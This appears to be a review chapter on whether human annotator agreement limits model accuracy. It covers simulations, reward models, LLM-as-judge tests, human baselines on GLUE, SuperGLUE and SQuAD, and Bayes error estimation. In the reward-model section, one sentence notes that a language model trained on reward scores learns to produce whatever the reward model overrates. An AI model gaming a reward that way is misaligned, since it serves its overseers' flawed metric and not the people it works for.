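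This happens because training averages out individual noise. If an annotator happens to label an item with x = 1 "negative", the fitted curve hardly moves, because the labels on hundreds of other items outweigh that one. Chance deviations in opposite directions largely cancel, and the curve approaches the true share of "positive" answers at each value of x. The model then picks the more likely label, which is the population's majority answer, even for items nobody has labelled. In effect, it combines labels across many similar items, much as a panel combines several people's labels on the same item. A single annotator's answers aren't averaged in this way, so they still contain all of that person's chance variation.

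The two simulated annotators follow the same curve, so they could also represent one person answering on two different days. An annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers is therefore not a ceiling either. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that real annotators also gave inconsistent answers across four language tasks. In an extreme case from the Twitter study, one person labelled over 40,000 Spanish tweets twice, and the two sets of labels had an alpha of only 0.244.

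Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic in several ways:

- **Thresholds.** One annotator could be readier to say "positive" than the other.
- **Noise.** The annotators could be as erratic as before or much more consistent.
- **Missing information.** A second number could affect the annotators' answers, with up to half the weight of x, while the model saw only x.
- **A noisy model.** The model could draw its answers at random from its estimated probabilities instead of always giving the more likely label.

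They ran every combination, 54 in all, 400 times each. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of them.

Differences in thresholds increased the model's lead. Suppose neither annotator makes random errors, but one says "positive" whenever x is above −0.5 and the other only when it is above 0.5. They disagree on every item in between, which is 38% of the total. A model with a threshold of zero disagrees with each annotator on only half of those items. It therefore agrees with each annotator 81% of the time, while they agree with each other 62% of the time. Pooling the labels of people with different standards leads a model to this kind of compromise.

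The model scored below the agreement between annotators in eight combinations. It lacked the second number in all eight, and in seven it also drew its answers at random. In the remaining one, the annotators were very consistent, had identical thresholds, and gave the second number the greatest weight tested. Such annotators have little noise to average out, so the model loses more from the missing information than it gains from averaging. Richie and colleagues regard a milder combination as realistic, with a kappa of 0.61 between annotators, slightly different thresholds and some missing information. In that combination, the model still scored above agreement.

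Richie and colleagues suggest that most earlier programs scored below human agreement because they lacked much of what people use when they read a text, not because agreement set a ceiling. This may explain why agreement seemed to be a limit for so long. Their simulation cannot show how often real models exceed agreement, because it gives the model a curve of the right shape from the start. Averaging also removes only the noise that differs from one annotator to another, so the model still learns any error that all annotators share.

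### What low agreement does predict

Low agreement still tends to go with low scores. In the simplest simulation, the model scored higher in repetitions where the annotators happened to agree more, with a correlation of 0.48.

Mathematically, the best achievable accuracy cannot be lower than the rate at which two people agree. Suppose two people agree on 64% of the items in a test with two possible answers per item. If people are unanimous on 28% of the items and evenly split on the rest, the best predictor matches a random person 64% of the time. If every item splits people about 76 to 24, it matches a random person about 76% of the time. Every other pattern of disagreement with the same agreement rate gives a result between these two. A low agreement rate also keeps the highest possible accuracy low.

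The old claim has persisted despite these corrections. Richie and colleagues list more than a dozen papers that repeated it after 2017, along with university lectures, and note that by March 2022 only seven publications had cited Boguslav and Cohen. James now advises against treating agreement as a hard ceiling. But in *ABACUS*, Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026) describe their automatic method for checking edited images as within about 0.10 of a "two-annotator human ceiling". Much of that checking involves counting the objects in a picture, which has a correct answer, so a program that counted more accurately than either annotator could agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

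### Reward models and preference data

Developers of language models often need to know which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model is a program that learns to predict this from past human choices, and developers use its scores to train a language model to produce answers that it rates highly. An automated judge is a language model asked to compare or grade answers. Researchers check reward models and judges by measuring how often they agree with people, and a natural comparison is how often people agree with each other.

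A typical reward model gives each answer a score. It predicts the probability that a person will prefer one answer to another from the difference between their scores, using the same curve as Richie and colleagues. Developers fit the model to a large number of choices by many people, often with only one choice per pair of answers. As in the simulation, training can average out individual departures, so a good reward model can agree with a random person more often than a second person would.

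People don't agree much on such choices. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report an alpha of 0.28 for MultiPref, a collection of preferences between language models' answers, 0.12 for one set of preferences about generated images, 0.04 for one about generated videos and 0.01 for one about synthetic speech.

If people have only two options and choose each equally often, an alpha of 0.28 corresponds to 64% agreement. The best achievable accuracy is then between 64% and 76%, as in the example above. An alpha of 0.12 corresponds to 56% agreement and a range from 56% to 67%. A reward model that correctly predicts 66% of individual choices might therefore have reached the limit on the image data, or it might have beaten a limit wrongly set at 56%. On data like MultiPref, it could be ten points short. It is impossible to tell without knowing how the disagreement is distributed over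 the items.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Automated judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with human judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the similarity is hard to interpret without a rule for how close the two percentages must be and how many items the comparison needs.

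Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply such a rule. Their test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, count how many of the other annotators gave the same answer as the judge, and how many gave the same answer as the person set aside.
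2. The judge wins the item if its count is at least as high as the person's, and the person wins if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the counts are equal, both win.
3. Check whether the judge's rate of wins is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the greater cost of human labels, and is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
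4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gave the panel's majority answer would win every item against every annotator. Such a judge would need access to the votes of the annotators it is compared with. A real judge has to predict those votes, and even one that always gave the whole population's majority answer would sometimes lose to a panel member by chance.

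The test covered six models, including GPT-4o, on ten data sets. The results depended on the annotators as well as on the models. In one task, crowd workers chose which of 16 relationships linked two words, and any two of them agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on just 38% of these items and passed. On MT-Bench it matched the majority of experts on 68% of the items but did not succeed against any of the three experts. MT-Bench was the only data set on which no model passed with any style of prompt. It had only 120 items, with about two expert opinions on each, so the failures may partly reflect a lack of data, and failing the test does not show that a model is a worse judge than a person.

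A single result for a whole data set can also hide large differences. When Calderon and colleagues looked separately at five features of skin lesions in photographs, all the models they tested passed on colour but had trouble with shape, such as irregular borders.

The test assumes that the same annotators label all the items. Preference data seldom meet this condition, because many people contribute a few choices each. Omar and colleagues therefore developed a version that does not require records of who gave which label. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and calculates alpha before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%.

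Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best style of prompt for each judge raised the number to 95. Results varied greatly between data sets. Every judge passed with a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed with a text collection called Loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90 and even the best judge lowered alpha to 0.61.

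In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the judge's label raised alpha above the level for people alone. We would expect this from a judge that often gives the majority answer, though it would be strange if human agreement were a ceiling. On the 70/30 benchmark, any two of three people agree 58% of the time. If a judge that always gives the majority answer replaces one of them, it agrees with each of the other two 70% of the time, and average pairwise agreement rises to 66%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, alpha rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on MultiPref and from 0.38 to 0.45 on *Scruples*, the collection of stories about who behaved badly.

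Higher agreement does not always mean better labels, so Omar and colleagues also checked their test on the CIFAR-10H photographs, whose original labels came from another source. Measured against those labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator. Eight of the nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for tasks where people are usually right (annotators averaged 94% accuracy here), but weaker evidence that it works for preferences, which have no separate set of correct answers.

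### What "human-level agreement" means for a judge

A judge that passes such a test can replace one annotator from the same group on the same kind of item, but its accuracy may still be far below the best achievable. On the 70/30 benchmark, a judge that agrees with a random person 58% of the time has matched human agreement, although 70% is possible. To score 58%, it has to give the majority answer on 70% of the items and the minority answer on the other 30%, as a typical person does.

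**Replacing a whole panel is riskier than replacing one person.** Different people disagree with the majority on different items, so a vote among five of them recovers the population's majority answer about 84% of the time. A judge that always makes the same choice on a given item still matches that answer only 70% of the time, however often developers query it. Its disagreements may also follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers. Such a pattern does more damage in a reward model, because a language model trained on its scores learns to write whatever the reward model overrates.

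The comparison also has to measure agreement the same way for judges and people. Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with a panel's majority but people's agreement with each other, and a majority is easier to match than an individual. On the 70/30 benchmark, a judge no better than an ordinary person would match the majority of five people 63% of the time, and would appear to beat the 58% agreement between two people.

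Matching people's answers is no achievement when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass their test once agreement between people, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1. They therefore recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes most of their own preference data sets for generated content. They also note that no test of this kind can fully guard against a bias that people and the judge share.

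A judge can agree well with people on average while ignoring a minority. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators with different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed the agreement test, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest that researchers who want to preserve such differences test each group separately or use a stricter version of the test, in which a judge also fails if it makes the labels agree much more than people do.

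## How human panels have been scored on real benchmarks

Many benchmark papers report a human panel's accuracy against the gold labels alongside the model scores, rather than the agreement between two people. The researchers' choices about hiring, training, pay and voting can each move this score by several points without changing the best achievable accuracy.

### The GLUE panel

In 2019 Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers to take GLUE and followed nearly the same procedure for each of its nine tasks:

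1. Each worker read short instructions and labelled 20 practice items. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue.
2. Five workers labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items (145 for the smallest task).
3. The majority answer became the panel's answer. For one task, which asks how similar two sentences are on a numerical scale, the researchers averaged the five ratings.
4. GLUE's organisers, who kept the gold labels secret, scored the panel's answers.

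The entrance test was weak because workers could press a button to reveal the correct labels and then change their answers. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the main work. The panel averaged 87.1 over the nine tasks. Google's 2018 language model BERT scored 80.5, and BigBird, the best system at the time, scored 83.9. Nangia and Bowman called the human score conservative because the workers had so little training. By early July 2019, less than two months later, the best system had reached 88.4, according to Wang and colleagues.

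The average conceals large differences between tasks. These are some of the results, for all the sampled items and for those on which the five workers were unanimous:

| Task | Panel | BERT | Panel, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 80.8 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
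| Does a sentence answer a question? | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Is a sentence grammatically acceptable? | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |

(The figures for grammatical acceptability are correlations multiplied by 100. The other task rows give accuracy in percent.)

### Why BERT beat the panel on Quora questions

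BERT's largest lead was on pairs of questions from Quora, where it had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs and the workers had learned from only 20. The labels also follow no rule that is easy to put into words. For example, a question about preparing for a job interview is labelled equivalent to one about preparing for a first job interview, but a question about which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education is not labelled equivalent to one about which countries offer Indian students free education. A careful reader could defend either answer for both pairs. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the material used to create the data set, and found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels.

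They also trained BERT on fewer examples. With 5,000 pairs it scored 82.2%, still above the panel, but with 1,000 it scored 77.8% and with 500 only 75.4%. So BERT's lead depended on having seen thousands of examples. From them it presumably learned, among other things, how similar two Quora questions usually had to be to be labeled duplicates, which nobody had told the workers.

Nangia and Bowman also compared the panel with BERT on only the items where the workers were unanimous. They reasoned that workers would split both on items the instructions failed to cover and on items that were hard in themselves, while BERT, with its large training sets, should struggle only with the hard ones. On the unanimous items, the panel's average lead over BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. The panel overtook BERT on two of the three tasks it had lost, and its deficit on the third, Quora questions, shrank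 from 8.9 to 3.1 points. Nangia and Bowman took the large gains on the Quora questions and news sentences as evidence that vague guidelines had held the panel back.

But this comparison favours the panel, because the panel's own votes determine which questions are counted. On the invented benchmark where every question splits people 70 to 30, a panel of five scores 73% against gold labels set by another five people. If we keep only the questions on which the first panel is unanimous, its score rises to 83%, although these questions are no easier than the rest. The best predictor scores 84% either way. Some of the wider gap on GLUE would therefore have appeared even with perfect instructions.

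This objection makes the Quora result more striking, because BERT stayed ahead even on items chosen in the panel's favour. On more than one in ten of those items, all five workers contradicted the benchmark's label. Either the workers did not know the convention behind these labels or the labels are mistaken.

### Linguists against crowdworkers

The grammatical acceptability task shows how much the choice of people can matter. In addition to the crowdworkers' score, it has a score from five linguistics doctoral students, who labelled 200 sentences for the data set's creators. Both panels used majority votes. Scores are Matthews correlations, where 1 is a perfect match with the gold labels and 0 is no better than chance. The students scored 0.713 and the crowdworkers 0.664.

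Nangia and Bowman attribute the difference to expertise. That is plausible, but the two panels labelled different samples of sentences, and sampling chance alone could produce a gap this large. BigBird scored 0.654, one point below the crowd's score and six points below the students'.

### SuperGLUE's stricter selection

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept the two-step procedure but made it harder to qualify. After up to 30 practice items, only workers who scored at or above the median could go on, whereas GLUE's threshold was meant only to ensure a reasonable effort. Five of the qualified workers labelled each of 100 test items per task, or all 146 in one small task. They earned an average of $23.75 an hour.

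Wang and colleagues measured human performance on four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and took the other four scores from earlier work. The human average was 89.8, compared with 71.5 for their best version of BERT. Part of the gap came from the choice of tasks. On a set of sentence pairs called PAWS, BERT scored 91.9% and human workers scored 84%, so Wang and colleagues left it out. They also dropped two other tasks on which BERT was ahead, and several on which the human lead was too small. They acknowledge that the workers' scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. A low human score could therefore exclude a task even if better-trained people would have done well on it.

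### Four human scores for SQuAD

Answers in the reading test SQuAD are stretches of text, so its main measure is a version of F1 based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A stricter measure, exact match, counts only answers identical to the reference.

For *SQuAD* (2016), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues paid extra workers $9 an hour to answer the test questions, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. They reported a human F1 of 86.8, based on how well one worker's answer matched the others'. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar test built on news articles, cites a human score on SQuAD of 90.5 from the SQuAD team but reports 80.7 using a different method. By 2018 the published human score was 91.2. A model that scored 85.8 that year was about five points above the lowest of these human scores and about five below the highest.

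Using one worker's answer also gives models a small advantage. The scoring program compares a model's answer with all the reference answers and counts only the best match. It compares the worker's answer with one fewer, because that answer can't serve as its own reference. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart, used each of three answers in turn as the human prediction and averaged the scores, for an F1 of 92.1. This avoids the arbitrary choice of one answer, but the result still measures the performance of individuals rather than a panel.

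In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) switched to a vote to score humans on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. They collected 4.8 answers per question on average, allowed about a minute for each and paid $10.50 an hour. They used the most common answer and broke ties by choosing an answer over "unanswerable" and a shorter answer over a longer one.

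| Version | How the answers became a human score | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | One person against the others | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Majority of about five | 89.5 | 86.9 |

People appear to do worse on SQuAD 2.0 than on the earlier version by one measure and better by the other. Voting probably raised both scores. About half the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer, and a person who recognises that a question is unanswerable gets full marks for it on both measures. The scores therefore can't show which version is harder for people.

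When machines overtook people is uncertain for the same reason. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives September 2018 for SQuAD 1.1 and March 2019 for SQuAD 2.0, based on F1 scores. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced SQuAD 2.0 in June 2018, some systems had already beaten the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1.

### Objections to "superhuman" scores

By 2023 the human panel ranked 23rd on GLUE's public leaderboard, 8th on SuperGLUE's and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. Tedeschi and colleagues examined how the human scores were produced and concluded that the scores could not support claims of superhuman performance, but that the evidence did not show people to be better than the models either.

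They say the most glaring problem is that people and models were tested on different items. On seven of SuperGLUE's ten tests (eight tasks and two diagnostic sets), people answered only a fraction of the items that the models did. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, people answered 100 of the 3,245 items. If researchers draw the smaller set at random, the human score is less precise, but it isn't biased up or down.

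Inconsistent ways of combining answers are a more serious fault, because they push scores in one direction. Most SuperGLUE tasks use a majority vote, but the human score of 80% for WiC, the test of word senses, is an average of individual scores. The overall human average of 89.8 therefore mixes individual and panel accuracy. If five people with 80% accuracy made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to get the same items wrong.

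Pay varied widely too. Workers earned $23.75 an hour on some SuperGLUE tasks but $3.60 on ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles. The rate for MultiRC, another reading test, is unknown. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some poor human results, such as the F1 of 81.8 on MultiRC, where the best system in their comparison reached 89.6. This is a conjecture, because the tasks differed in many ways besides pay and nobody compared results on the same task at different pay rates.

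Tedeschi and colleagues also found gold labels that look wrong. One BoolQ passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the gold answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad is "true". For one MultiRC question, "mass of the object" is labeled correct and "the object's mass" incorrect. Careful readers lose points on such items, but a model may match the gold answers by learning patterns in the labels.

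Twenty-five people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen answered six WiC items. One item asks whether "line" has the same sense in a sentence about a dead telephone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line". The gold answer is yes, but 14 of the 25 said no. Six items are too few to estimate how often the majority contradicts the gold answer, but the near-even split shows that people who work with language can disagree about what counts as the same sense.

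### The precision of a 100-item test

Suppose that a panel would get 90% of all possible items right, and that researchers test it on 100 of them. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × 3 ≈ 6 points either way

With 500 items, as in most GLUE tasks, the margin of error is 2.6 points. SuperGLUE's panel scored 89.0% on 100 BoolQ items, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. The five leading systems that Tedeschi and colleagues list scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, which is above the human score but well within its margin of error.

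A perfect score also leaves a panel's true accuracy uncertain. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the panel got all 100 items right. A panel whose true accuracy was 97% would do that about one time in twenty. The same five systems scored between 97.4% and 99.4% on the full test of 500 items, so it is unclear whether they were less accurate than the panel.

These margins cover only the choice of items. The choice of people adds uncertainty that a longer test does not remove. If individuals' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 12 randomly chosen people has a margin of about 4.5 points either way from this source alone. Giving people and models the same items reduces the effect of item choice on the comparison, since an unusually easy sample raises both scores, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of people.

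### Three co-authors as the human score

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) avoided several faults of earlier comparisons. It tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. People and 13 models did the same items and were scored with the same measures, in 26 combinations of task and language. The people averaged 77.6 and the best model 80.1.

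The human scores came from three of the paper's co-authors, all men between 20 and 35 with experience in language technology. Two of them did each English task, and one did each task in another language. Most tasks had between 20 and 50 items. On Arabic sentiment, for example, the human score of 95.0 comes from one person who made about two mistakes, while the best model scored 77.5. El Assadi and colleagues calculate confidence intervals, and in 14 of the 26 combinations, models fell outside the human interval. For measures such as accuracy, these intervals show how the same person might have done on other items, not how other people would have done.

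The lowest human scores tended to come from tasks where the two annotators disagreed. When they assigned emotions to short texts, their kappa was 0.39 and they scored 45.8%, while the best model scored 75.4%. When they grouped scientific papers by topic, they agreed no better than by chance and scored 49.2, while the best model scored 84.6. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models often look superhuman on such tasks because they reproduce regular patterns in the labels, not because they understand the texts better. They recommend that benchmark makers clarify or drop tasks where people agree too little.

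Their explanation may be right for these tasks, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. A model that averages out individual noise will also beat single annotators by a wide margin where people disagree most, without having learned anything false. The models also led on tasks that were not ambiguous. In ranking English search results by relevance, where annotators agreed well, the best model scored 96.4 and people scored 87.2.

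El Assadi and colleagues regard human scores as a "diagnostic signal" rather than a limit on what models can reach. A low human score prompts a closer look at the items. For instance, in a Russian test of sentence similarity, the gold labels give some pairs the top rating even though one sentence contains much more information than the other.

### Whom researchers test now

Recent benchmarks differ in whom they test and what help they allow. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. Scoring these groups separately can show how far the result depends on education. Participants could use a calculator and a dictionary but no search engine or chatbot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 paid online fact-checkers, who could consult the internet and AI tools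 as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Its human baseline therefore measures people with access to these tools, which may be the right comparison for office work but not for unaided human ability.

The number of answers per item also varies. *GAIN* (2026), which asks whether to follow a workplace rule, break it or consult a superior, had seven workers judge each of 1,200 scenarios. The workers read the same instructions as the models, and dummy scenarios with a prescribed answer identified inattentive workers. *RAIL* (2026), a test of listening skills, had 24 adults each answer 100 of 640 questions, an average of fewer than four people per question. It averaged the adults' scores instead of taking a vote, and scored the models on the same 640 questions.

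*PICon* (2026), a test of whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent, recruited participants through personal contacts in five waves and stopped at 63 because the human averages no longer changed significantly. This is a weak check because each comparison was between the whole group and the same group before the latest wave, so the two overlapped. In the last comparison, 53 of the 63 people were in both. The researchers acknowledge that a stable average also does not make the group representative.

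### What to report, and about whom

Tedeschi and colleagues ask benchmark makers to describe their annotators' backgrounds, training and pay, and to publish every individual answer. With those answers, anyone can recalculate the human score as an average or a majority vote, or find the best and worst annotator. For a test like WiC, comparing the average with the majority vote would show how much voting helps.

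The most detailed rules for reporting human results concern tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set a minimum for each part of a developer's report and a higher standard for full credit. For human tests, the minimum includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also give margins of error, disclose any important differences between the human test and the model's, and explain how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took.

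In an invented example in the standard, 15 experts earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores, and have eight hours for the test. They average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be eight points above the experts' average but still inside the interval.

In this field, a model can appear more dangerous than it is if tired or unmotivated experts score too low. McCaslin and colleagues also cite two points from a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. Researchers should ideally calculate in advance how many participants they need to detect a difference of a given size, and shortening a test to save money can make the human results less comparable with the model's.

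Developers who don't test people have to explain why and offer another point of comparison. If they compare a new model only with earlier models, each generation can look like a small step even when the absolute level of performance has become worrying. At first, developers did not fully follow these rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and finds noticeable differences.

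McCaslin and colleagues usually want experts as the comparison, because they want to know whether a model can do what only specialists could do before. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to know how close AI systems are to the general abilities of people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they therefore propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. People and systems would get the same instructions, examples and tools.

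They also replace the single human score with a distribution. For each of ten abilities, such as memory or reasoning, they would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost everyone in it. They prefer the 99th percentile to the best individual score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They say even a system at that level would need further study, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

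The meaning of a high percentile also depends on the gold labels. On the 70/30 benchmark, a typical person matches the panel's labels 63% of the time and the best predictor 84%. On a test of a few hundred such questions, that predictor would outperform practically everyone in the sample just by giving the most common answer to each question.

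## Estimating the ceiling from a few labels per item

The best achievable accuracy is the average of each item's largest vote share. On a real benchmark, researchers have to estimate these shares from panels, usually of three to five people. The obvious method, treating each panel's votes as if they were the whole population's, sets the ceiling too high.

### Why small panels exaggerate agreement

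Suppose a yes/no question divides the population exactly in half, so that no predictor can match a random person more than 50% of the time. Three people answer it. With probability 1/4 they all agree, and the largest share of the votes is 100%. Otherwise they split two to one, and the largest share is 66.7%. The average is

1/4 × 100% + 3/4 × 66.7% = 75%

Three votes cannot split evenly between two answers, so one answer always seems to be ahead. The table gives the average share of votes for the leading answer in panels of different sizes.

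| Labels per item | Population split 50/50 | Population split 60/40 | Population split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 70.2% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 60.5% | 80.0% |

A panel's largest vote share overestimates the ceiling on average. The population's majority answer gets, on average, the same share of a panel's votes as it has in the population. The panel's largest share is never smaller than the majority answer's share of the same votes, and it is larger whenever another answer wins.

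Adding items does not correct the overestimate. On the benchmark of three forum comments, where 100%, 80% and 60% of people say "no", three labels per comment give an average ceiling of 86.7% instead of 80.0%. With thousands of comments of each kind, the estimate would converge on 86.7%. Having more possible answers makes the overestimate worse. If seven answers are equally popular, the best predictor is right 14% of the time, but the largest share among three votes averages 47%.

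### Direct estimates of the Bayes error

For questions with two possible answers, Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by taking the smaller vote share for each item and averaging across items. If the shares are exact, this estimate is correct on average, and with 10,000 items it falls within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time. Shares from small panels make the estimated error too low and the ceiling therefore too high.

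*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, derives how fast this bias shrinks as labels are added. On an item that splits people 80 to 20, the bias is at most about 0.27 divided by the number of labels. On an evenly split item, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels reduce it by a factor of about three. The total bias therefore depends mostly on how many items are close to evenly split.

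They apply their result to CIFAR-10H, which has roughly 50 labels per photograph. Under the earlier formula by Ishida and colleagues, the bias could be as high as 55.7 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 under the new one. But the lower figure depends on assuming that the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, the test error of a Vision Transformer on the original labels. If the Bayes error for the less certain CIFAR-10H annotators could be as high as 0.5%, the bias under the new formula could be almost one percentage point.

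Ishida and colleagues also show that the bias disappears if we know which answer the population favours on each item. We then count the votes for the other answer, even when that answer wins the panel's vote. On a comment that splits people 60 to 40, these votes average 40% of the total for a panel of any size, so even one label per item is enough.

It is hard to know which answer the population favours, especially on close items. A separate panel could decide, but it would sometimes choose the less popular answer, making the estimated ceiling too low. Suppose three people choose the answer for each of the three comments, and a fourth person's label tests their choice. The choice matches the label 75.6% of the time on average. Using the same three votes both to choose the answer and to test it gives 86.7%. The true ceiling, 80.0%, lies between the two. Any benchmark with a few separate labels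 per item allows both estimates, one too low on average and the other too high.

In another test, Ishida and colleagues collected several labels for each test picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, shoes and bags. They grouped the ten classes into two, one of which contained shirts, dresses, coats and similar garments. They estimated the Bayes error, the minimum possible error rate, at 3.48%. An ordinary image-recognition network had an error rate of 3.85% against randomly drawn human labels. Since small panels of labelers make the estimated minimum too low, the network may have had even less room to improve than this difference of 0.4 points.

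### When the soft labels are distorted

Sometimes the available numbers are not vote shares at all. A doctor may say "I'm 90% sure" and be right only 75% of the time, and a reviewer's score of 6 out of 10 is not a 60% chance of acceptance. Ushio and colleagues correct such numbers with a method called isotonic calibration, which needs one actual label per item:

1. Sort the items by the given score, such as the reviewers' average rating of a paper.
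2. Find a probability for each item such that the probabilities never fall as the scores rise. Among all such sequences, choose the one closest to the actual labels (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), measured by squared error.
3. For each item, take the smaller of this probability and one minus it, and average the results.

They prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows, even if the original scores are badly distorted, as long as those scores rank the items correctly.

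Calibrated forecasts can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Suppose half the items in a collection are positive and anyone can tell which ones. A forecaster who says "50%" for every item is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the true value is zero.

Ushio and colleagues compared ten calibration methods on real data by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether each estimate rose as it should. Isotonic calibration finished in the top three on five of six collections. Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve, did so on all six, although they have no proof that it should work.

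But isotonic calibration does not correct for small panels. Inoshita tried a simplified version on GoEmotions, treating each emotion as a separate yes/no question. This version gave an average minimum error of 2.74%, the same as the uncorrected vote shares gave. A method that accounts for the small number of labels gave 3.69%.

### The BEST score

Such methods use the votes on all items to interpret the votes on each one. Three votes are little evidence about a single item, but the votes on thousands of items show how often people disagree. If panels of three are nearly always unanimous, most items are probably easy, and a unanimous vote is strong evidence that nearly everyone would agree. If panels often split, some of the unanimous votes probably occurred by chance.

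Lourie and colleagues turned this idea into an estimate called BEST for *Scruples*, their collection of moral judgements. They model the votes in two steps. Each item's vote shares p come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. The vote counts Y then come from a multinomial distribution, which describes N independent people choosing answers with probabilities p:

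p ~ Dirichlet(α)

Y ~ Multinomial(N, p)

The numbers in α, one for each answer, describe the collection as a whole. Large values mean that the shares are similar from item to item, and values near zero mean that people are almost unanimous on most items. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the α that makes all the observed votes most probable.
2. For each item, combine α with the votes. The updated distribution of the shares is Dirichlet(α + Y), so α works like a set of imaginary votes added to the real ones.
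3. Draw a set of shares for each item from its updated distribution. Give these shares to an ideal predictor and score its predictions against the benchmark's labels.
4. Repeat the third step 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

For a yes/no question with α = (2, 2), three "yes" votes and no "no" votes give a Dirichlet(5, 2) posterior. The expected share of "yes" is 5/7, or 71%, instead of the observed 100%. In 11% of draws from this posterior, "no" has the larger share, so the ideal predictor's answer differs from the unanimous panel's. With α = (0.2, 0.2), the expected share of "yes" would be 94%. Panels of three would be unanimous on 40% of items with α = (2, 2) and on 79% with α = (0.2, 0.2), so the observed rate of unanimity can distinguish the two values.

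Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated votes, for which they knew the ideal predictor's actual score. The table gives the relative error of the estimate.

| Simulation | Accuracy | F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes like those on the *Scruples* stories | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three annotators per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Shares from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

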